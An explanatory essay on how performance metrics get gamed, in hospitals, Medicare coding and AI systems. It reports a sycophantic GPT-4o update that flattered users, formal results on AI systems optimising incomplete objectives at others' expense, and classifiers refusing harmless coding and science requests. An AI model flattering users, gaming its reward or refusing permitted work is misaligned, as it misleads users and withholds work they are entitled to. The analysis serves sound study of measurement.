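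In March 2026, England's health department still held no data on how many people were waiting for follow-up appointments for glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys sight, or on how long they waited, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Glaucoma* (2026). The government does track how soon eye patients start treatment after referral. That month 72.9% were within the standard, up 4.6 percentage points in a year, according to another ministerial answer from the UK Parliament.

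Follow-ups could be measured as well. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Measuring follow up timeliness and risk for performance reporting improvement actions* (2021) describes an indicator that counts an appointment as timely if it falls within 25% of the intended interval. A patient due back in four months would have to be seen within five. Wales already applies a similar rule to new and follow-up patients together, which prevents a hospital from improving its score by moving delays from new patients to follow-up patients. Even so, delays remain common. The Welsh Government's *Eye care measures for NHS outpatients* (2024) covers about 158,000 cases in which a missed date risked irreversible harm or another serious outcome, and only 49.5% were within the limit.

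*Hospitals' star ratings and clinical outcomes*, by Rowan, Harrison and colleagues, offers evidence on whether a good star rating is related to the quality of care outside the targets. It compared the 2001–02 ratings of 102 English hospital organisations with deaths among their adult critical care patients. Mortality was about 4% lower in organisations with three stars than in those with none. But the higher-rated organisations tended to be teaching hospitals whose patients were less severely ill on admission, and after adjustment for this the relationship was no longer significant (P = 0.4).

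The result also gives no sign that hospitals earned their stars at the expense of critical care, since those with more stars did not have worse results. Rowan and colleagues had not expected any relationship, because the ratings depended on a small number of process measures and one hospital can contain both good and bad services. A more surprising result comes from Sweden, where a quality register ranks hospitals specifically on their care for heart attacks and related conditions. Aspberg, Kahan and Johansson (2024), in *Lack of associations between hospital rating and outcomes*, found no association between a hospital's score and mortality among patients with these conditions.

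Where researchers could measure unrewarded care, neglect was usually small and took more than a year to appear. The Bristol case was far worse, and nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. The evidence is weakest for care that leaves little trace in the records, such as listening to a patient's worries. Ho and colleagues cite a survey in which patients reported slightly worse continuity of care after the framework began. They also cite interviews in which many staff said they paid less attention to patients' own concerns, but neither source can show how much care patients lost.

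### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

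The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each seemed beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In the shorter account, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

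OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. The company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their results were not yet used in release decisions. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

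The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but that managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. OpenAI describes a less clear warning, saying that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than the judgement of people who had talked to the model.

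In Bevan and Hood's terms, avoiding sycophancy was a priority with no indicator. OpenAI also treated user approval as a dial, which measures performance directly, when it was only a tin opener, which signals a need to investigate. A thumbs-up can mean that an answer was useful or that it was flattering. The testers' unease was also a tin opener, and investigating it might have revealed the problem before the release.

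OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began returning users to the previous version on Monday. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results were good.

OpenAI trained its next major model against sycophancy directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On an offline test, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. The live results are more convincing because the offline test used fixed messages that may have resembled the training conversations.

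At that point OpenAI still found emotional dependence on the model hard to measure, partly because it seemed rare. Two months later, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it published results from new tests in this area.

The two-task model only partly fits this episode. *k* was positive for the doctor because time and energy are limited, and a language model doesn't get tired. But a model can't tell a user in the same reply that their business plan is both bad and brilliant, so rewarding approval can reduce honesty. Other qualities don't compete with approval. Users generally like correct arithmetic, for instance, so rewarding approval may improve it.

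### Formal results on incomplete objectives

The connection with economics is well known in AI research. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates Holmström and Milgrom's work to specifying rewards for AI, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's reward to a contract. People leave things out of contracts because covering everything is impossible or too expensive, and developers leave things out of rewards for similar reasons.

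In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such omissions cause harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The person gives an AI system a fixed objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the system maximises that objective.

Their example is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of all four, and limited resources mean that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, and the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows how the system changes from a starting point chosen for illustration.

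| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | about 7.1 each | 0 each | about 14.1 | about 14.1 |

The system is useful at first, and someone who stopped it midway would be pleased with the result. If it continues, the person it serves ends up worse off than at the start, while the objective keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its lowest possible value. They also prove that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes the objective includes. This requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

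These assumptions are strong. Because every attribute is assumed to use resources, cutting one that the metric omits always frees resources for the others. That rules out halo effects, which British researchers did find. Another assumption is that the system never stops optimising, but doctors in the UK framework had limited time and could ignore an indicator, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. The result is best read as a warning about what happens if strong optimisation continues without correction, not as a prediction that every incomplete metric will do harm.

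Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is to have the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody can list everything that matters. The second is to keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time, which works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. However, they assume that the person sees the full state of the world before each revision, including the attributes that the objective omits. A company that looks only at its metrics doesn't have that information, which is a good reason to have people use the AI model and read its conversations.

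Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, take a statistical approach. They treat a metric as the sum of the true goal and an error, and ask what happens to the goal among cases with higher and higher scores. A company does something similar when it generates many answers and keeps only the best-scoring ones. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as the score rises |
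|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The goal approaches its maximum and the metric stays informative |
| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, but its correlation with the metric falls to zero |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

Which one occurs depends largely on how common extreme errors are. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign. Suppose the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. Among answers that score above a very high threshold, the goal averages about 80% of the threshold. The metric can no longer rank these top answers reliably, but choosing high-scoring answers still improves the goal on average.

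The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good answer. Earlier work assumed the error was unrelated to the goal and found a weak effect in this case. Majka and El-Mhamdi built an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and found a strong effect. The goal also fell faster when the error's tail was somewhat lighter, so the effect depends on how the error relates to the goal as well as on how heavy the tail is.

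User approval could behave like this example if the most flattering answers are both the highest rated and the least honest. Nobody has shown that it does, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. A developer can get some evidence by having people read the highest-scoring answers, where a heavy-tailed error would do most of its damage.

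## Which cases are counted: patient selection and AI refusals

A hospital can improve its score without treating anyone better by avoiding or excluding patients who are likely to worsen it. Researchers have studied this practice, called patient selection, most closely in heart surgery, using the report cards that New York and Pennsylvania introduced in the early 1990s. An AI system's score can change in a similar way when the system refuses a request, gives no answer or passes the user to a person.

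### How turning patients away lowers a death rate

Suppose 100 patients are candidates for bypass surgery. The operation carries a 1% risk of death for 80 of them and a 10% risk for the other 20, who would face a 20% risk without it. The table compares what happens if surgeons operate on everyone and if they decline ten of the high-risk patients.

| | Operate on all 100 | Decline ten high-risk patients |
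|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths after surgery | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Reported death rate | 2.8% | 2.0% (1.8 of 90) |
| Expected deaths among declined patients | 0 | 2.0 |
| Expected deaths among all 100 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The reported rate would also be 2.0% if those ten patients were better off without surgery. If their risk of death without it were only 5%, declining to operate on them would reduce expected deaths among all 100 patients from 2.8 to 2.3. Someone who sees only the reported rate can't tell these situations apart.

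Surgeons do turn patients away for good reasons. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* describes a unit that did not operate on 12.8% of the patients referred to it. In two thirds of these cases, the surgeons declined because they thought the risk was too high. The patients who did not have surgery were more likely to die over the next two years than those who did, but they were also sicker, and nobody knows how they would have done with an operation.

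Risk adjustment removes the reward for selection if the model's data identify the high-risk patients. In the example, expected deaths would then be 2.8 if the surgeons operate on everyone and 1.8 if they decline ten, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1 either way. But if the data don't distinguish the two groups and the model assigns every patient a 2.8% risk, expected deaths among the 90 patients are 2.52. With 1.8 actual deaths, the ratio is 0.71, and the surgeons look much better than average.

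Surgeons often know things that the risk-adjustment model leaves out, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is when the database may record only that the patient has it. Dranove and colleagues add two reasons surgeons might choose healthier patients even if the adjustment is right on average. Results for sick patients may vary more, so a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation. Weaker surgeons can also hide the difference between themselves and better ones by operating on healthier patients, for whom skill matters less.

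### What the heart surgery report cards did

Dranove and colleagues tested for selection using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. The records covered about 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients and 970,000 elderly bypass patients across the United States.

Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in states with report cards and subtracts the change over the same period in states without them. It assumes that both groups of states would have followed the same trend without report cards. They measured how sick patients were by hospital spending on each patient in the year before admission. For bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, this spending fell by 7.0% between 1990 and 1994, from $4,850 to $4,511. In all other states it rose by 0.1%, so the simple difference is about 7 percentage points.

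Records of bypass patients alone could not show what happened to people surgeons turned away. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so surgeons have time to choose their patients. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients almost always stay at the hospital where they first arrive, so hospitals have little control over who is in the group of heart attack patients. The group also includes many candidates for surgery, since 16% of elderly heart attack patients in 1994 had a bypass within a year. Prior spending on heart attack patients rose by similar amounts in New York and Pennsylvania (8.5%) and elsewhere (9.4%), which supports the assumption that the report cards did not change who was in the group.

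After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that, because of the report cards, the patients selected for bypass surgery were 3.7% to 5.3% less severely ill. They found no such decrease among heart attack patients.

The report cards also seem to have helped sick patients reach suitable hospitals. Severity varied 2% to 5% less among heart attack patients within each hospital. Average severity at teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a stand-in for high-quality ones, rose by about 15% relative to other hospitals. Among bypass patients, severity fell by more than a sixth at non-teaching hospitals but hardly changed at teaching hospitals.

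The table gives the estimated effects on heart attack patients in the year after admission. "Sicker" patients are the 29% who had been in hospital in the year before admission. Each cell gives two estimates, one based on New York's report cards starting to affect care in 1991 and the other on their starting to do so in 1993. Angioplasty, an alternative to bypass surgery, opens a blocked artery with a balloon.

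| Effect of report cards | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery (percentage points) | +0.8 / +1.4 | +0.2 / −0.1 |
| Angioplasty (points) | −1.7 / −1.0 | −1.5 / −1.7 |
| Readmission with heart failure (points) | −0.2 / −0.2 | +2.1 / +2.1 |
| Readmission with another heart attack (points) | −0.2 / −0.1 | +0.4 / +0.4 |
| Death (points) | +0.4 / +0.1 | +0.4 / +0.8 |
| Hospital spending | +2.9% / +3.3% | +6.2% / +5.2% |

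The table's only statistically significant effect on deaths is the 0.8-point increase among sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Healthier patients had more operations with little benefit, and sicker patients had worse outcomes at higher cost.

The evidence that selection occurred is stronger than the evidence on how it harmed patients. Among sicker patients, bypass surgery rates barely changed, and angioplasty rates fell by less than heart failure readmissions rose, so even if every patient who missed an angioplasty had been readmitted with heart failure, that would not explain the whole increase. The researchers also point to delays in treatment and to changes in care that their data did not cover. The harm is easier to explain when they compare New York and Pennsylvania only with Connecticut, Maryland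 and New Jersey. In that comparison, bypass surgery among sicker patients fell by about 1 point and angioplasty by 2, while heart failure readmissions rose by 1.5, but the increase in spending was not significant.

### Why other studies found an improvement

Surgeons' own accounts support the finding of selection. In a survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63% of cardiac surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. Dranove and colleagues describe the 63% as accepting only healthier candidates, which overstates what the surgeons said. The survey can't show how many patients went without an operation. Many of these specialists also had a low opinion of the report card, which may have influenced their answers.

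Studies of New York by Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) were much more favourable. Peterson's team found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 0.7 percentage points more in New York than elsewhere. The team also disputed that the state's surgeons were turning patients away, since elderly New Yorkers had become more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack. But Dranove and colleagues also found an increase in bypass surgery, all of it among healthier patients, so a rise in the overall rate doesn't rule out that surgeons were turning sicker patients away.

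Dranove and colleagues then repeated their analysis using only bypass patients, as the earlier studies had. The share who died within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. The researchers could therefore conclude from the same Medicare data that report cards saved lives or that they harmed the sick, depending on which patients they counted. Surgery may also have improved, but a study of surgical patients alone can't separate that from a change in which patients had surgery.

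The study covers at most four years of report cards, and the long-run effects may have been better. According to MDedge, a medical news site, Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein found that New York's reports from 1989 to 2002 did not shift patients towards better hospitals, but that surgeons with poor grades were more likely to stop practising. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found that Pennsylvania's surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information about their own performance as to profit. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, report that some outcomes improved modestly but that high-risk cases were avoided, although their review did not formally assess the quality of the studies it covered.

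### Denominators that the provider does not control

Dranove and colleagues suggest that report cards should cover everyone with an illness, not only those who had a particular operation. In the worked example, the hospital would report deaths among all 100 candidates. Declining the ten high-risk patients would raise its death rate from 2.8% to 3.8%. Turning patients away would lower the rate only if they were safer without surgery.

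Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that report cards in California and Wisconsin, which were organised by illness, changed who had surgery. This is weak support for organising report cards by illness, because the two states used less detailed records and the researchers had not expected much effect from these report cards.

Counting everyone with the illness also has drawbacks. Most heart attack patients never have a bypass, so the death rate among all heart attack patients is a weaker measure of any individual surgeon's performance. The rate would still need risk adjustment, and hospitals record the diagnoses themselves, so they would still have some influence over who is counted.

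### Exception reporting in British family practice

Some exclusions protect patients. The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework lets practices remove a patient from an indicator's denominator if, for example, the patient declines treatment, ignores repeated invitations, cannot tolerate the drug or is too frail to benefit. Doctors call this exception reporting. Without it, a doctor might lose money by respecting a patient's wishes.

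The rules also give practices an incentive to exclude patients. A patient who meets the target counts as a success even if the practice has excluded them, so an exclusion can raise the score but never lower it. If 72 of a practice's 100 diabetic patients meet a target, excluding ten of the other 28 raises the practice's score from 72% to 80%.

*Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (Doran, Fullwood and colleagues, 2008) examined 8,105 practices in the framework's second year. The median practice excluded 5.3% of its patients. Exclusions were most common for indicators that required giving a treatment or achieving a result such as controlled blood pressure, and least common for routine checks. Legitimate use would produce this pattern, since a patient who can have their blood pressure measured may still be unable to take a drug to lower it. Gaming could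 also produce it, because treatment and outcome targets are the hardest to meet. The study found little evidence of widespread gaming and estimated that exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the programme's cost.

Some practices excluded far more patients than average. In the first year, about 1% of English practices excluded more than 15% of their patients. *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2010) found a more direct sign of misuse in Scotland, where practices that had fallen short of the level for full payment tended to exclude more patients the next year.

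The framework has several safeguards. Practices must record a reason from a fixed list for each exclusion, so an inspector can compare it with the patient's notes. Officials publish exclusion rates, which makes practices with unusual rates easy to find. On most indicators, a practice can also earn full payment without reaching 100%, even if a few patients miss the target. Publishing a second score that counts the excluded patients, as the Tower Hamlets researchers did, would show how much a practice's result depends on excluding them.

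### Refusals and substitute answers in AI tests

Hard cases can drop out of an AI system's score when the system refuses, replies without answering, or hands the user over to a person, or when the user gives up. If this happens more often with hard cases than easy ones, the success rate among the remaining cases will overstate how well the system performs overall.

How evaluators count refusals can greatly change a model's score, as tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed in June 2026. Anthropic used classifiers, programs that screen each prompt, to block many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Evaluators could accept the refusal or have a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports both results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 ranked second, with 93.18%,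 when Opus 4.8's answers were included, and 94th, with 55.56%, when refusals counted as failures.

The effect was also large for its successor on the SRE Bench test. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that substitute models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% when the evaluators counted those tasks as failures.

Which figure is more useful depends on what the customer will receive. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, included the substitute's answers, which it needed for about 8% of the tasks in its main index. As a measure of Fable 5 itself, the resulting score is like the survival rate of a hospital that transfers its hardest patients and counts their survival as its own. But it is the right score for a customer who has the same substitute switched on, because that customer will get those answers. Counting refusals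 as failures suits a customer without a substitute.

Another option is to leave out the refused tasks, which is fair only if other models are scored on the same reduced set. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports this comparison. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. On the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%.

There is no sign that Anthropic blocked these questions to improve its scores. Blocking more of them can lower a score even when a substitute answers. Anthropic later re-released Fable 5 with a stricter classifier that diverted more harmless coding requests, and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model's score on a software engineering test fell by about 10 points. Anthropic therefore lacks the surgeons' motive for selecting cases, but anyone comparing models still has to check which cases each score covers.

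A model can also refuse partway through a task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of its biology tests, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. An operator that counts only refusals of the opening request would miss these.

A single refusal rate is hard to interpret because refusing is the right response to some requests, just as declining to operate is right for some patients. Harmful and harmless requests need separate denominators. Anthropic does this for Claude Opus 5, reporting how often it responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones.

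### When a conversation counts as resolved

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a conversation as resolved if Fin gives an answer and the customer then either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more help. If a customer leaves out of frustration after Fin's answer, the conversation therefore still counts as resolved and the business pays. The business may also pay when a customer asks for a person and then stops replying to requests for information.

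Intercom does not charge if the customer leaves before getting an answer, or if Fin hands over to staff because it detects frustration. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but not if they give up and phone instead.

Its competitor Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity and uses AI to check that the agent's reply was relevant, though a relevant reply can still be wrong. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* divides resolutions into "contained" and "verified" ones and bills only for the verified ones. The reported resolution rate now includes both, and Zendesk warns customers that it may rise as a result. A manager who missed the announcement might think the agent had improved. Zendesk also complains that the market's definition of resolution "varies wildly".

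Suppose an AI agent has 100 conversations. Forty customers confirm that it helped, 25 get an answer and leave silently, 20 go to a member of staff, and 15 leave before getting an answer. The resolution rate is 40% if the company counts only confirmed successes and 65% if it also counts the silent customers. If it then drops the last two groups from the denominator, the rate is 100%. Counting silence as success goes further than patient selection, because a hospital that turns a patient away can't count that patient as a survivor.

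To do the equivalent of counting every heart attack patient, the company would count every conversation users open and report each type of ending separately. It could then contact a random sample of the silent customers to find out how many still had a problem. This would still miss people who had stopped using the agent after earlier refusals, just as a hospital's referral records miss patients whose cardiologists no longer try to refer them.

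### Wrong guesses and unanswered questions

The choice of denominator can mislead even when every question stays in the test. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), that penalises wrong guesses but not admissions of ignorance. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it left unanswered or answered only partly. It also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Two hypothetical models show how these measures differ.

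| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 15 |
| Not answered | 30 | 15 |
| Hallucination rate | 30 of 60 = 50% | 15 of 30 = 50% |
| Net score | 10 | 55 |

Both models guess on half of the questions they can't answer correctly. The hallucination rate measures this tendency well, but not how often users receive false information, which happens twice as often with Model A. The rate can also get worse when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had left unanswered, it would still give 30 wrong answers, but its rate would rise to 75% because only 40 questions would remain in the denominator.

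A model can also get a low rate by answering very little. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. In September 2026, a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in the Artificial Analysis ranking, at 1%, but other models led on accuracy and net score.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1, with substitute answers included, has the highest accuracy at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies about 22 wrong answers. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does the user more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.1 is better if the harm is smaller than that.

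## Who supplies the data: upcoding, self-reporting and audit

A hospital can also improve its score by changing what it records about the patients it does treat. Suppose it treats 1,000 patients, 30 of them die, and the risk-adjustment model expected 25 deaths. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.2, which looks 20% worse than average. The hospital then starts recording patients' other illnesses more thoroughly. For 200 patients, an extra diagnosis raises the predicted risk of death by 2.5 percentage points, which adds 5 expected deaths. The ratio falls to 30/30, or 1.0, although the care and the number of deaths have not changed.

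The hospital gains only if it changes its records more than other hospitals do. Statisticians usually fit these models to data from all hospitals, so if every hospital recorded more illness, each diagnosis would predict less risk and the average ratio would return to 1. A hospital that hadn't changed how it records illness would then look worse than before.

### Why recorded illness rises

Recorded illness can rise because patients are sicker, because staff are recording real conditions they used to leave out, or because someone is recording conditions that patients don't have. Only false records can be fraud, but people often use "upcoding" for both false records and fuller ones, because either can raise a score or a payment without any change in care.

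On 1 January 2011, Medicare raised the number of secondary diagnoses a hospital could list on a claim for each stay from 9 to 24. In *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) studied 48 million stays at 2,850 hospitals. They found that the average number of recorded conditions jumped by 18.4% at the changeover, from 1.89 to about 2.24. Sicker patients can't explain this increase, because patients don't become that much sicker overnight and their average age did not jump.

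The team then checked whether the fuller records were better at predicting which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They measured how often a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who wasn't, so guessing would score 50%. Adding the recorded conditions to the model raised the score from 60.9% to 64.7% before the change, and from 60.4% to 65.1% after it. Sukul and colleagues call the improvement minimal and conclude that coding had changed more than patients had. Hospitals may mostly have been listing real but less important conditions that the old form had no room for. The result doesn't suggest that the new diagnoses were false, since invented ones would probably not have improved prediction at all.

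Federal payments for adopting electronic records had a more selective effect. After hospitals qualified for them, they recorded 0.195 more conditions per stay for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, for which Medicare was penalising readmissions, but slightly fewer for other stays. This suggests that hospitals recorded more where it would help their scores.

### Private Medicare plans

In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers run the plans, one extra diagnosis can raise Medicare's payment to the insurer by thousands of dollars. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an example in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). Medicare would have paid a plan $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if the plan had also reported that he had vascular disease.

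Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for procedures, so they have little reason to list every diagnosis. Medicare uses their records to set how much it pays private plans for each diagnosis. A plan that records more diagnoses than those doctors would therefore gets more money for the same patient. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) estimated that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare.

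MedPAC estimates that the excess was about 14% in 2024 and projects 10% for 2026. Medicare cuts all private plans' scores by 5.9% to compensate, but that would still leave them about 4% too high in 2026, at a cost of $22 billion. The uniform cut is also unfair to some plans. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose excess was smaller than the cut, while eight insurers averaged more than 20% above traditional Medicare.

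These estimates rest on the strong assumption that coding explains any difference in risk scores that remains after the commission compares people of the same age and sex who are also alike in whether they live in an institution and whether they qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. MedPAC (2026) acknowledges in a separate presentation that the method attributes none of this difference to private plans having sicker members. A memo from an advocacy group for private plans, *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), cites an analysis by Medicare officials that puts the excess at only 1.5% to 2%. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, describes an advocacy campaign to discredit the commission's findings. The commission has also lowered its own projection for 2025 from 16% a year ago to 12% now, mainly because of new data.

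Laboratory results offer a check that doesn't depend on the plans' coding. MedPAC describes a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues that used medical records and laboratory data. It found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, though diabetes was more common. But another study found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. A third study followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years, but they did not use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise.

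These studies make it unlikely that sicker patients explain much of the excess, but they can't separate fuller recording from fraud. If doctors in traditional Medicare recorded obesity in only half of their obese patients, a plan that recorded it in all of them would report twice as many cases with no false ones. The commission says separating the causes is often impossible with the available data.

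Insurers find extra diagnoses by paying staff to search medical records for ones that doctors did not report, and some apparently use AI to choose the records most likely to bring in money. They also collect diagnoses through health assessments, some of them in members' homes. Diagnoses that appeared only in these two sources brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half of the excess. Several lawsuits allege that insurers searched for missing diagnoses without checking whether the ones they had already submitted were correct. Such a search can bias the total upwards even if every diagnosis it adds is accurate, because it corrects only the errors that cost the insurer money.

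### What Medicare's audits catch

Medicare audits some plans after paying them by checking whether patients' medical records support the diagnoses. For payments up to 2017, it audited roughly 5% of contracts a year and sampled 201 members from each. Audits of 2007 data found overpayments of well over 10% for most contracts examined. But Medicare recovered only $13.7 million from 37 contracts, because it reclaimed money only for the 7,437 people sampled.

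Making a plan repay only the overpayments found in an audit sample is a weak deterrent. If a plan with 50,000 members is overpaid by an average of $300 per member, it receives $15 million too much. Repaying the excess for a sample of 201 members would take back only about $60,000. Applying the sample's error rate to the whole plan would recover far more, though with some statistical uncertainty.

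The audits also miss much of the excess by design, because auditors accept any diagnosis that the medical record supports, even if a doctor in traditional Medicare would never have reported it. They can therefore find false diagnoses but cannot measure the effect of an unusually thorough search for true ones.

Changing which diagnoses earn plans money has done more. From 2024 Medicare phased in a new risk model that removed some diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often, and limited the value of others. For example, Medicare now pays the same for diabetes with and without complications, because plans had been reporting complications far more often. MedPAC estimates that the excess in 2024 would have been about 9% under the new model alone and 18% under the old one alone. It warns that insurers may adapt.

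Medicare has also proposed ignoring diagnoses from record searches unless the insurer has linked them to a particular visit. Matthew Fiedler of Brookings (2026) says the unlinked diagnoses raised average risk scores by an estimated 1.8% in 2021. Insurers could regain some of that increase by linking the diagnoses to visits, and he observes that Medicare seems to have assumed in its estimate that they would regain little.

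### A smaller effect in Norway

Norway's public hospitals receive part of their income according to the types of case they treat. Many types come in pairs, with a higher payment if the patient has complications. *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals* (Anthun, 2021) used records of 11 million hospital stays and found that the share of paired cases recorded as complicated rose from 27.9% in 1999 to 44.0% in 2006, then fell to 42.5% in 2012.

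If hospitals were relabelling patients, the average patient would look healthier in both groups. Suppose three patients aged 50, 60 and 70 are in the simple group and two aged 80 and 90 are in the complicated group. Moving the 70-year-old to the complicated group lowers the average age from 60 to 55 in the simple group and from 85 to 80 in the complicated one, although no patient's age has changed. In Norway, the average age fell in the simple group, but in the complicated group it rose slightly until 2005 before declining. This only partly supports relabelling as the explanation for the early increase.

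Anthun also tested whether hospitals recorded complications more often where the extra payment was larger. Most of the apparent response to payment came from differences in the kinds of patients in each group. Before adjustment, each additional unit of payment weight was associated with 39% higher odds of a complicated code. Adjusting for patients' age, length of stay and other characteristics reduced this to 15%. For 2008 to 2012, with further adjustment for readmissions and deaths, it was 5%, which Anthun treats as no effect.

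Norwegian hospitals have less to gain from upcoding than American insurers, because most belong to the state and one hospital's extra income comes out of the others' budgets. A committee also audits their coding and takes money back for misuse, though typically less than 0.1% of a hospital's budget. Nobody has shown how much of the hospitals' restraint is due to the committee.

### Nursing homes that reported on themselves

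American nursing homes used to report their own staffing for Medicare's public star ratings. When Medicare switched to payroll records in 2018, recorded staffing was lower at seven in ten homes, with an average fall of 12%, according to Kaiser Health News and the New York Times in *Most Nursing Homes Overstated Staffing for Years* (2018). Not all of the difference was due to false reporting, because the old figures covered the two weeks before an inspection, when a home might have brought in extra staff.

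Homes also report residents' falls. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls*, used hospitals' payment claims to identify falls that had led to hospital treatment for a serious injury. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them. The hospitals had no stake in a home's rating and had to record the injury to be paid.

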